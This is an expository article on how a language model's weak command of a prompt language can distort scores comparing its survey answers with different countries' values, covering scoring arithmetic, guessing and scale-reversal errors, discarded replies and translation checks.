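# Language proficiency as a confound when comparing how well AI models match different cultures' values

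## What is being compared, and why the prompt language matters

Over the past few years, researchers have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions about religion, family and politics from international opinion surveys. They then compared the models' answers with those of people in particular countries. Each comparison produces an alignment score, which measures how closely a model's answers match a population's. Many researchers ask the questions in the local language, meaning the population's main language. This choice of prompt language can change the score for reasons that have little to do with values.

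In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi et al. (2024) had models answer survey questions in the role of real Egyptian respondents and scored the answers against the respondents' own, with partial credit for near misses. Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, trained mainly on English text, scored 47.95 out of 100 with English prompts and 44.67 with Arabic ones. The model may have seen too little Arabic to learn what Egyptians value, or it may just read Arabic badly and would lose a few points on any Arabic questionnaire, even one unrelated to values.

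AlKhamissi and colleagues lean towards missing knowledge of Egyptian culture as the explanation. The English result fits poorly with that, because with English prompts LLaMA-2 matched the Egyptian respondents slightly better than the other three models in the experiment did. The problem seems to have arisen mainly with Arabic prompts, which is compatible with both explanations.

### How an alignment score is made

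The human answers usually come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. Its interviewers give a standardized questionnaire to a representative sample in each country. Most recent work on language models uses the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, so the human answers can be years older than the model. According to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page, an eighth wave began in January 2024, with interviews planned through 2026.

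A typical item has respondents rate how important family is in life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not important at all). Researchers rarely use the questionnaire unchanged. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which models tend to refuse, and replaced "your life" with "human life" in others. This left 143 prompts. Researchers then compute a correlation or a distance between the model's answers and the population's, using either the average answer to each item or the share of people choosing each option.

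Here is the arithmetic on four invented items, with every answer rescaled so that 0 means full disagreement and 1 full agreement.

| Invented item | Population average | Model, English prompt | Model, local-language prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| God is important in my life | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Hard work brings success | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Divorce is justifiable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most strangers deserve trust | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

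With the English prompt, the model's answers differ from the population's by 0.20, 0, 0.20 and 0.20, an average distance of 0.15. With the local-language prompt, they differ by 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, an average of 0.25. The correlation with the population's answers is 0.98 in English and 0.18 in the local language. The English answers put the items in the right order but are bunched towards the middle, which increases the distance but barely lowers the correlation. Most of the drop in the local-language correlation comes from the item about strangers, without which the correlation would be 0.87. The model may have a wrong idea of how trusting these people are, or it may have misread that item or reversed the scale.

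Averages hide disagreement within a country, so many researchers compare whole distributions. One common measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers in one distribution that would have to change for it to match the other. If 62% of a population says yes and the model only answers "yes", the distance is 0.38, and no other single answer would come closer. Part of a reported distance can therefore reflect the spread of opinion among people.

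Libovický computed the mean squared difference between countries' average answers and got 0.009 for the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. Technical settings can change a model's distance from a country, on the same measure, by more than either of these gaps. A small Mistral model that reasoned step by step before answering was 0.022 from the American averages when he drew many random samples of its answers, and 0.188 when he always took the most probable next word. Anyone comparing two prompt languages therefore has to hold these settings fixed.

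Models can also appear to match a country well because its values are close to the average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 20 countries with a different questionnaire, Hofstede's Values Survey Module, and found that the models gave middling answers whichever country they were supposed to represent. By raw distance, the models matched India best, mainly because Indian values lie close to the average of the 20 countries. To correct for this, the paper divides a country's own distance from that average by the model's distance from the country. On this ratio, the United States ranked highest at 1.99 and India fell to 1.02.

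### Three tasks that go by the same name

Studies of cultural alignment differ in what they ask the model to do. Some give it only the survey question and record its own answer. Others ask it to answer as a person from a given country. A third group asks it to predict how people in that country would answer.

Only the prediction task has a clearly correct answer, the survey figure. When a model gives its own answer, differing from Egyptians is a mistake only if someone has decided that it should sound Egyptian to Egyptian users. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) take roughly this view. They leave open whether answers should vary with the prompt language, and treat closeness to a country's values as the goal only when the prompt asks for that country's perspective. A model's own answers can also be hard to interpret. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural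 Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) point out that survey-style questions often draw neutral or safety-minded replies, so a low score may reflect trained caution.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested whether such framings are interchangeable. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 language-country pairings, such as Hindi for India, French for Canada, and Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Each question came in four versions. One had only the question in the relevant language, and the other three added country naming, which told the model which country the question concerned: "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt", or "How do you think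 someone from Egypt would answer?", translated as needed. Each model answered every version of every question once per pairing, for a total of 21,008 responses.

Their measure takes the distance between the model's answer to the plain English question and the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the same distance for the answer under the new prompt. A positive result means the prompt moved the model's answer closer to the population's answers.

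| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction works best for three of the four models, and it beat role-play in all 13 pairings for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Claude's results barely differ across the three prompts that name a country. The absolute gains are modest; GPT-5.4's distance, for example, fell from 0.343 to 0.270 under prediction. Gemini's top figure is somewhat suspect because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts. Its refusals clustered in Arabic and, less strongly, in Russian and Hindi, so the prompt language also affected which questions counted.

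The language-only column is the most relevant to the Egyptian puzzle. Switching language moved GPT-5.4's answers by a substantial 0.137 on average, but they ended up very slightly further from those of the matching population. Qwen's answers moved by 0.128 and ended up clearly further away. For three of these models, changing the language did not bring the answers closer to those of the people who speak it.

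The experiment leaves open how much language skill contributed. Wedgwood and colleagues asked about Jordan only in Arabic, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.4 would have predicted Jordanian answers better in English. Jais-2-8B-Chat, a model built for Arabic, scored −0.022 when predicting answers in the three Arab countries, where all four general models scored above zero. That result doesn't settle the question either, because Jais is a small model and may be worse at forecasting surveys in any language.

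Models can understate cultural differences even when their task is to predict people's answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the way people in 90 societies rate everyday behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings. The predicted differences between societies were on average less than half the size of the measured ones. They were still too small when the prompt asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society. Prompts in the local survey language, tried for 16 societies, raised the average correlation with the survey by 0.04 to 0.12. Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out.

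### What changes with the prompt language

When a researcher replaces an English question with an Arabic one, at least four things change together.

- The model's language proficiency, meaning how well it understands and writes a language whatever the subject, may be lower. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite earlier work on GPT-3.5 in which prompts in other languages could limit performance even on tasks that do not depend on language. That model is old by now, and the size of the gap in a current one has to be measured afresh.
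- The model receives a language cue, the hint about the user's culture that the prompt language itself gives. A question in Hindi suggests an Indian user even if nobody mentions India.
- Different knowledge may come within reach. Cultural knowledge is what a model has learned about a population's values, norms and customs, and some of it may surface more easily in one language than in another. Researchers found this in mBERT, an early multilingual model, which was likelier to produce information from a culture when they prompted it in that culture's language.
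- The question itself changes. A translation can be milder or stronger than the original, and even a careful one involves choices: AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians do not use in daily conversation.

These effects can offset each other. Suppose the language cue and better access to local knowledge together raise a score by 5 points, while weak comprehension lowers it by 5. The two prompt languages then give the same score, and a researcher who looks only at the scores will conclude that language makes no difference.

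A confound is a factor that differs between the compared conditions and can produce a difference that is attributed to something else. Language proficiency is a confound in the Egyptian example if the 3.28 points are interpreted as a fact about values. It can distort comparisons between countries even more when each population's questions are asked in its own language. Comparing Egypt in Arabic with the United States in English changes both the country and the language, so a model with poor Arabic will look biased towards American values even if it knows both societies equally well.

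Averaging over many countries does not remove the confound, because models tend to have a weaker grasp of both the grammar and the culture when a language has little text online. Sukiennik and colleagues report a very strong correlation between a country's alignment and the amount of web content in its main language. However, the United States is far above every other country on both measures and could produce much of the correlation alone. Even a correlation that held without the United States could reflect either language proficiency or cultural knowledge.

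### What each explanation would mean for a repair

Suppose a developer wants to raise LLaMA-2's score for Egypt when it is prompted in Arabic. If the score is low because the model's Arabic is weak, the model needs more and better Arabic text of every kind, including news, recipes and arithmetic. Texts about Egyptian opinion would help mostly because they are in Arabic. In the meantime, a user could ask in English and name Egypt in the prompt.

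If the model lacks knowledge of Egyptian culture, better Arabic will improve the wording of its answers but won't correct them. The developer then needs material about Egyptian life, in any language the model reads well, and should expect the same errors with English prompts.

The model may also already contain the knowledge but not express it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) found that models often default to English-centred responses in other languages, and that stating the cultural context significantly improved how well the responses fitted the local culture. In that case, more training data of either sort may be a waste of money, and naming the country is a cheaper first step. Dang and colleagues shifted the values that three open models expressed by altering the models' internal activations,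 without retraining. General performance was largely preserved, though shifting a model along one cultural dimension also moved it along another. If a bad translation caused the gap, the developer should correct the questionnaire and leave the model unchanged.

Weak Arabic and a poor match with Egyptian values can both lead a model to give a poor answer to an Egyptian who asks in Arabic, so someone choosing a chatbot for Arabic speakers may reasonably care about the score before any adjustment for language proficiency. A developer trying to fix the model needs to know how much each problem lowered the score.

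## How weak language skill changes an alignment score

A model with poor Arabic can make several kinds of errors on an Egyptian questionnaire, and some of them raise its alignment score. Each kind produces a different pattern of answers, so a check that detects guessing may miss a model that consistently misreads a question.

### What goes wrong in the answers

The simplest failure is guessing. A model that cannot understand a question, or loses track of which number stands for which option, may pick an answer almost at random. It will often pick a different one when the researcher asks again.

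A model that is weak in a language may choose the middle of the scale. It then gives the same answer every time, so its answers look consistent. Models do this to some extent in English too. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions. On scales with eleven options, all but the smallest model chose the middle one significantly more often than any other. They did not compare languages, so their results don't show whether weak language skill strengthens this tendency.

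Misreading a negation or the direction of a scale lowers an alignment score more per question than guessing does. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that would otherwise answer 2 answers 9 if it reads the scale backwards. If the answers are balanced around the middle of the scale, reversing one answer in ten lowers a correlation of 0.60 with the population's answers to 0.48. Guessing on the same questions would lower it only to 0.54.

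A model can understand a question and still appear to reverse its judgment, because the meaning of yes and no can be unclear after a negative question. An English speaker who disagrees may answer "Do you not agree?" with either word, and other languages have their own conventions. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. They scored replies that began with yes or no twice, once by the opening word and once by the whole sentence, which another model classified. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Stronger judges rechecked a sample of the conflicts after negative questions and agreed with the whole-sentence reading in 93–96% of cases.

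The convention also varied by language. For negative questions built around an adjective such as "wrong", the models used yes to mean "it was wrong" (and no to mean the opposite) in 97% of English replies but only 21% of Chinese ones. A researcher who always counts yes as "wrong" could therefore report that the models' moral opinions differ between English and Chinese when their sentences express the same opinion in both. Huang and colleagues recommend scoring the sentence, or offering lettered options that spell out each position.

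A model may also recognize only the topic of a question and give the answer most common in English text about that topic. Its replies are then fluent and consistent, and they raise the score for populations whose views are close to American ones and lower it for most others. A model that understands the question but lacks cultural knowledge may answer the same way.

High agreement between languages doesn't show that a model understands all of them. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' value profiles on a 40-item questionnaire across prompt languages and found correlations of at least 0.954. Widespread random answering would have lowered those figures, but a model that falls back on English answers everywhere would produce the same agreement as one that understands every language and has one set of values.

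The last two failures can occur when a model prompted in Swahili answers in English. If the model only has to give a number, nobody will notice the switch. If it reasons in English before giving the number, the researcher records a partly English answer as a Swahili one, which can shrink a real difference between the prompt languages. If a script searches the English reply for a Swahili option label, it will find nothing and discard the reply.

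Models also produce replies that fit none of the options. *BLEnD* (2024), a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures, called for answers of one or a few words, but models often wrote long sentences, especially in languages in which they followed instructions poorly. Discarding such replies changes which questions count towards the score.

### What guessing does to a correlation

Suppose a model has a steady position on each question, and each recorded answer is that position plus a chance error. The errors have no connection with the population's answers, so they don't make the two sets of answers rise and fall together any more or less. They do spread the model's answers out more widely, and a correlation divides by that spread. The result is a standard formula from psychological testing:

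measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation is between the model's steady positions and the population's averages. Reliability is the share of the variance in the model's answers across questions that comes from its steady positions. A researcher can estimate it by running the questionnaire twice and correlating the two sets of answers. The population's averages usually come from a thousand or more respondents, so their error is small enough to ignore.

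If a model has a true correlation of 0.60 in both prompt languages, and a reliability of 0.90 in English and 0.50 in the local language, its measured correlations are 0.60 × √0.90 = 0.57 and 0.60 × √0.50 = 0.42. The model's values are the same in both languages, but the gap of 0.15 looks like a failure to represent the culture.

Averaging repeated answers removes most of the gap. With ten repeats per question, the reliability of the averages in the local language rises from 0.50 to 0.91, and the measured correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.57. A researcher can also divide the measured 0.42 by √0.50 to recover the 0.60. Both remedies correct only for errors that vary between runs. A model can have perfect reliability if it misreads a question the same way every time, or if its settings make it always choose the most probable next word.

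### Strong opinions, moderate opinions and even splits

Guessing affects distances differently, making societies with strong views look worse matched than moderate ones. Suppose that, for every population, 30% of a model's answers are random and the rest match the population's average exactly. On a scale from 1 to 10, the random answers average 5.5. If a population's average is 2.0, the model's average is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 3.05, which misses by 1.05 points. If the population's average is 5.0, the model's average is 5.15, which misses by only 0.15.

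More repeats don't help here, because they only estimate the 3.05 more precisely. They do restore the correlation if the model guesses equally often on every question, because its averages then shrink towards 5.5 but keep their order and relative spacing. A high correlation with a large distance is therefore a reason to look at the individual answers. Guesses are scattered across the whole scale, whereas the answers of a model that favours the middle cluster there.

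The same noise can make a model look better. Suppose a population splits evenly on a yes/no question, and the model answers yes 90% of the time when it understands the question. The total variation distance is 0.40. In a language it can't read, the model answers at random, so it says yes half the time and the distance falls to 0. Someone comparing the two scores could wrongly conclude that the local language had brought the model's values closer to the population's.

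Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this pattern across 43 models, using questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models strongly preferred certain positions and labels, such as the option marked "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel these preferences, the answers came close to uniformly random, whatever the model's size. The models consistently seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were spread most evenly across the options. These models are several generations old, and current ones may guess much less in English, but guessing is harder to rule out in languages with little training text.

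Low language proficiency can therefore hide misalignment as well as create it. An unchanged or improved score in the local language is not evidence that the model understood the questions. Using a correlation across many questions partly guards against this problem, because pure guesses don't correlate with anything.

### Five checks, in order

The checks below start with the one that takes the least work. Each has to run in both English and the local language, because a fault that is equally common in both explains little of the gap between their scores.

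| Check | Procedure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Ask each question many times in the same words | Guessing | Any mistake the model makes every time |
| Paraphrases | Reword each question within the same language | Answers that depend on a particular word or phrase | A steady retreat to the middle or to English answers |
| Reversed options | List the same options in the opposite order | Preference for a position, confusion about the scale's direction | Misunderstanding of the question itself |
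| Comprehension items | Ask about the wording and the scale, with one correct answer | Misread negations and scales | Missing cultural knowledge |
| Counts of unusable replies | Count refusals, off-scale replies and replies in the wrong language, by question | Gaps in the data that differ between languages | Wrong answers in the right format |

Repeating or rewording questions measures a model's self-consistency, which is how far its answers stay the same. As a first check, self-consistency shows how large a gap could arise by chance. Some researchers later use it as a predictor in a regression. Libovický needed about 100 sampled answers per question before the mean squared difference settled to within 0.005 of its final value, and several hundred for a measure based on whole distributions. Most earlier studies drew between one and ten. An uncertainty of 0.005 is more than half the gap he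 reports between Americans and Britons, so a handful of samples can't support conclusions about differences of that size.

Findings on whether models answer paraphrased questions consistently are mixed. *The Generation Gap* (2024) found inconsistent answers to 56.3% of 249 World Values Survey questions across eight prompts. Most of the inconsistencies were small, though. For 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. Using 8,000 questions, Moore, Deshpande and Yang judged the models relatively consistent across paraphrases in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024).

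*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the check to a comparison between languages. Models answered 62 political statements in English, Spanish and French, in both an official and a paraphrased wording. The correlation between their average answers to the two wordings ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. Several shifts between languages remained after the rewording, including those of GPT-4o and Mistral Large on social questions, but other estimates for single models changed substantially. A gap between two prompt languages is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless it clearly exceeds the gap between two wordings in the same language.

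Some of the instability may come from the questionnaire format. *Knowing But Not Doing* tried five wordings of each task. Questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% when the models chose what to do in a described situation.

Rupprecht and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on how reversing the answer options affects models' responses to World Values Survey questions. They asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered forms, for 167,400 simulated interviews in total. Llama-3.1-8B picked the same option more than twenty times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Reversing the options left the spread of answers unchanged on 69% of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B, and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together changed almost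 every model's answers more than any single alteration did.

Newer models still have a mild preference based on the order of the options. Those tested by Huang and colleagues chose the second of two options about 55% of the time. The order was balanced, so a model unaffected by it would do so about 50% of the time.

The check is more informative when researchers also vary the prompt language. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested models on 24 questions from the official translations of the European Values Study in eight languages. They used every possible order of the five answer options, two kinds of label and three ways of ending the prompt, which made 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer in only 59% of versions. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree"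 with "strongly disagree" raised the figure to 77%.

In the seven models that Labat and colleagues examined closely, the prompt language predicted the answer better than an arbitrary formatting choice, the order of the options, after an adjustment for the much larger number of orders. In every language, all seven models rejected giving men priority for jobs, but their answers on whether having children is a duty to society varied by language. These results can't show whether the models express different values in Czech and French or understand one of the two less well.

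Comprehension items directly address whether a model understood a value question. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) points out that asking the question with more and more prompts doesn't establish this. *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (2024) offers a starting point, with 200 simple questions on subjects such as algebra and astronomy, machine-translated from English into 136 other languages. The questions are culture-neutral, meaning they require no knowledge of a particular culture.

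A general quiz may be easier to understand than a survey, so the researcher should add items built from the questionnaire. One item could read: "Maria thinks divorce is never justifiable. On a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always, which number should she choose?" A second version would say that Maria does not think divorce is always wrong, and ask whether 1 could be her answer. If a model passes in English but fails in the local language, it has trouble with the wording or the scale, though the translation could also be faulty. If it passes in both, a low alignment score is less likely to come from misreading the scale.

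### Open and closed answers

Most studies make the model choose from a list, because free answers are hard to score. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested how this affects the results. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer ten World Values Survey questions as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. Each question came in four formats: the usual list of options, the same list reversed, an open question that required a clear stance, and an open question that the models were invited to answer freely. GPT-4o then matched the open answers to survey options, and its choices were the same as the researchers' own in about 96% of a sample.

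The results for Germany are the most useful for comparing prompt languages. Scores are out of 100, with partial credit for near misses, and are averaged over the five models.

| Answer format | English prompts | German prompts | German minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed options | 69.2 | 63.4 | −5.8 |
| Listed options, reversed | 70.9 | 70.5 | −0.4 |
| Open, clear stance demanded | 60.4 | 71.9 | +11.4 |
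| Open, free answer | 72.4 | 79.3 | +6.9 |

The models seem to represent Germans better in English when they answer from the usual list, but better in German when they answer open questions. The persona and the underlying questions were the same, so which language did better depended on the answer format. Ten questions are too few for precise estimates, but testing only one format would have missed the reversal.

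Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better when they have more freedom. Their English scores only partly support this, since the lowest one came when the prompt demanded a clear stance. Their Bengali scores are unreliable for comparing languages because, for every model, the scores in each of the last three formats repeat the English scores from the previous format, which looks like a copying error.

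Open answers also have a drawback. Up to 7% of them fitted none of the options, often because the model replied that as an AI it had no opinion, whereas every reply in the two list formats fitted one. All of those came from the German and American roles and none from the Bangladeshi one. A researcher comparing prompt languages should try both list and open formats on at least a subset of questions and report whether the gap has the same sign in both.

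### When the failures drop out of the data

Researchers usually discard unusable replies and score the rest. This biases the score unless the discarded questions resemble the others. Suppose a model holds the same opinions in English and Bengali. Its average distance from Bangladeshis' answers is 0.15 on 70 plainly worded questions and 0.35 on 30 complicated ones, or 0.21 overall. In Bengali, the model garbles its replies to the 30 complicated questions, and the researcher discards them. The Bengali distance is then 0.15, so the model's weaker Bengali makes it appear to match Bangladeshis better in Bengali than in English.

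The researcher can remove this false advantage by scoring both languages only on questions with usable replies in both. The comparison is then fair, but it covers only the easier questions. The researcher can also test how much the missing replies could matter by filling them in with the smallest and largest possible distances. In this example, with distances between 0 and 1, the Bengali score could be anywhere from 0.105 to 0.405, which is too wide a range to show which language has the better score.

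A high overall rate of usable replies can hide the problem. In the experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues, 96% of interviews produced a valid answer on average. But on questions about elections, Qwen2.5-7B either broke the format or chose "don't know" in 91.3% of cases, even with the original wording. A score based on its remaining answers would include almost nothing about elections. Refusals can also cluster by language, as Gemini's did in the experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, so researchers need to count usable replies separately for each language and topic.

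Dropping whole models causes a similar distortion. Labat and colleagues began with more than thirty models and kept the seven that gave their most common answer to over 40% of a question's versions on average, compared with 20% for guessing. This cutoff is understandable because a model that answers at random has no values to study, but it removes the models whose answers are most likely to be affected by weak language skill. The results for the remaining seven therefore provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

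The threshold also pooled all eight languages. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a question within a language, but its most common answer to each question appears in only three of the eight. Its agreement would be 37.5%, so it would have failed the test, even though it would be a clear example of a model whose values change with the language. Applying the threshold within each language avoids this. The researcher should still publish the excluded models' scores, because a model that answers consistently in English but not in Czech is direct evidence of the confound.

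## Checking that the translated questions mean the same

A model can be fully proficient in Hausa and still get a low alignment score for Nigeria if the Hausa question means something different from the English one. The model will give the same answer on every run and pass comprehension items about the scale, so the low score looks like a difference in values. If the translation is garbled, the meaning of the question is unclear, so the model's answers vary between runs and its Hausa looks weak.

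According to the *Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a good survey translation keeps the content and format of each question similar, retains the range of the answer options, and presents respondents with the same stimulus. The answer options are easy to overlook, but if "agree" becomes a phrase closer to "fully agree", a model with unchanged views will choose it less often on every question that uses that scale.

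### Start with the wording that people answered

The best text for comparing a model with a population is the one the interviewers used, even though a new translation of the English questionnaire may be more accurate. The respondents reacted to the interviewers' wording, including any mistakes in it.

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) examines how web content in a language relates to alignment. For the study, native speakers compared official World Values Survey questionnaires with the English version and found differences in several languages.

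| Official version | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|
| Vietnamese | "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer" became a statement about a mother who spends too much time working |
| Hausa | The word used for crime, *ta'addanci*, means terrorism |
| Swahili | *Imani* does not fully convey "religion" |
| Russian | The term for "housewife" means something like an owner who is at home |
| Shona | Some questions use unfamiliar wording |
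| Mandarin | One item leaves out "long-term care" and another leaves out "for a man" |

These differences probably vary in importance. The Mandarin item omits "for a man" but still concerns a man beating his wife, so its meaning is hard to mistake. The Vietnamese change matters more, since someone can approve of mothers having jobs and still think that too much work harms children. The Chinese questionnaire also lacked 18 of the questions, so researchers need to check which items interviewers asked in each country.

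Kazemi and colleagues recorded the differences but kept the official wording, because the survey answers depended on it. They also noted that reviewers can disagree about which differences are significant, so dropping every flagged question would have made the selection partly subjective.

Using the official wording solves one problem but creates another. Suppose 70% of Vietnamese respondents agreed with the official item about mothers, but only 50% would have agreed with an accurate translation of the English. A model that predicts Vietnamese opinion perfectly would give the following answers.

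| Question put to the model | Prediction | Apparent error against the survey's 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Official Vietnamese item | 70% | 0 points |
| New Vietnamese translation of the English item | 50% | 20 points |
| Original English item | 50% | 20 points |
| English translation of the official Vietnamese item | 70% | 0 points |

A researcher who used only the official Vietnamese and the original English would wrongly conclude that the model knows Vietnam better when prompted in Vietnamese. The last row uses an English translation of the official Vietnamese item. This changes the language but keeps the meaning that respondents saw, so the 20-point gap disappears. This version is worth adding for any item that reviewers flag.

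Sometimes the official local wording isn't public. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in 12 Asian countries and territories. Pew's interviewers had used local languages, but the public files gave the questions only in English. The researchers recruited experienced translators, about 70% of them native speakers, and assigned some questions to more than one. The translators settled disagreements by discussion, or a senior bilingual reviewer made the final choice. The work cost $125 in total, so expense is a weak reason to skip it.

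Shankar and colleagues report strong agreement between translators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures how often people put things in the same category, after allowing for chance. It is hard to interpret for translations, because two translations can be worded differently and be equally good. Agreement among new translators also can't show that their text matches what Pew's interviewers read out.

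### The procedure and its blind spots

A researcher can check a questionnaire in five steps.

1. Obtain the official text in each language and record every change to it. If the researcher edits an English question, as Libovický did when he replaced "your life" with "human life", the other languages need the same edit. Official text can contain mistakes, and a model may have seen both the questionnaire and its published results during training.
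2. Commission an independent translation from English, ideally by two people working separately. Differences between their versions reveal ambiguous phrases. Both may still misread the same English idiom, or the language may have no close equivalent for a word.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the original translate the result back into English. This back-translation can reveal missing words and reversed meanings. It often hides differences in tone, and a skilled translator may turn a clumsy sentence into good English without noticing the problem.
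4. Ask native speakers to review the text. At least one should read it without the English and explain what each question asks, since a reviewer who knows the intended meaning can easily read it into a bad translation. A single reviewer may also mistake a regional preference for an error.
5. Run the model again with the second translation, and compare both the answers to individual questions and the final score. This shows whether the choice of translation affects the result, but a flaw that both versions share will go undetected.

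The second and fourth steps resemble a standard method for human surveys called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretest and documentation). *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) describes how two translators work independently and then meet a reviewer to reconcile their versions. Someone makes the final decisions, and members of the target population try out the questionnaire. Studies of language models rarely have the budget for a full pretest, but asking even five local people to explain the questions in their own words could reveal an error like the Hausa one.

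Researchers often rely on back-translation alone because they can do it without knowing the language. Mohler and colleagues advise against this and recommend team translation. Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined the method using records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same back-translations with the original, they did not consistently find the same supposed flaws. After native speakers checked the translations directly, Behr found that back-translation had uncovered some problems but had also raised a number of false alarms and missed many other problems.

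Automatic scoring has similar weaknesses. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) translated 600 English questions about relationships, family, friends and work into 12 languages. For each question and language, a translation model produced 32 candidates and translated each one back into English four times. A second program represented the meaning of each back-translation and the original question as vectors and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning that the vectors point in the same direction. From the five candidates with the highest average scores, the researchers chose the one whose scores varied least.

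Their Korean example shows what such a score can miss. The original question was "How can I ask my parents to respect my privacy?" One rejected candidate means roughly "How will my parents respect my privacy?", which drops the idea of asking them. It still scored 0.929, higher than the 0.879 average for the selected Korean translations across all questions. The selected translation of this question is in an impersonal written style and scored 0.978, while a version in polite spoken Korean scored 0.974. English grammar doesn't mark this difference in style, so back-translation gives almost no evidence of which version a Korean speaker would find natural.

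### What changed with a second translation

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests the fifth step in detail, using 62 political statements in English, Spanish and French. The statements come from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Its publisher provides official Spanish and French versions. The researchers made a second version in each language by translating the English with the program DeepL. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 DeepL translations differed from the official text.

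Five models answered each version four times. The researchers averaged the answers to each statement and correlated the averages from the two translations. The English results of their paraphrase check are a useful comparison.

| Model | Spanish, official and DeepL | French, official and DeepL | English, original and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.935 |
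| GPT-5.2 | 0.955 | 0.968 | 0.947 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.954 |
| Mistral Large | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.914 |

The correlations between translations are all between 0.93 and 0.97, except for GPT-3.5 in French, at 0.83. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the five models, seems to be sensitive to wording in general, since its correlation was only 0.81 when the researchers reworded the English. Its lower correlation in French therefore isn't necessarily a sign of poor French. For the other models, a second translation changed the pattern of answers about as much as a paraphrase did.

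High correlations don't guarantee that the final scores agree, because small changes in one direction can add up over many questions. In English, the paraphrases moved four models' economic positions by 0.9 to 2.5 points, even though the correlation across all models was 0.92. Several of the shifts between languages were no larger than these, including GPT-5.2's economic position, which was 1.7 points further left in French than in English. The researchers caution that wording may not explain all of the change in English, because they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions.

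The shifts between languages mostly persisted when the translation changed. With the official versions, 13 of 30 shifts were robust, meaning that they stayed on the same side of zero in at least 90% of trials in which the researchers resampled the statements. Twelve of the 13 kept their direction and remained robust with the DeepL versions. The exception was Mistral Large's leftward shift in Spanish, which shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points. Six other shifts were robust only with the DeepL versions. Researchers using a single translation could therefore have reached a different conclusion on seven of the 30 comparisons.

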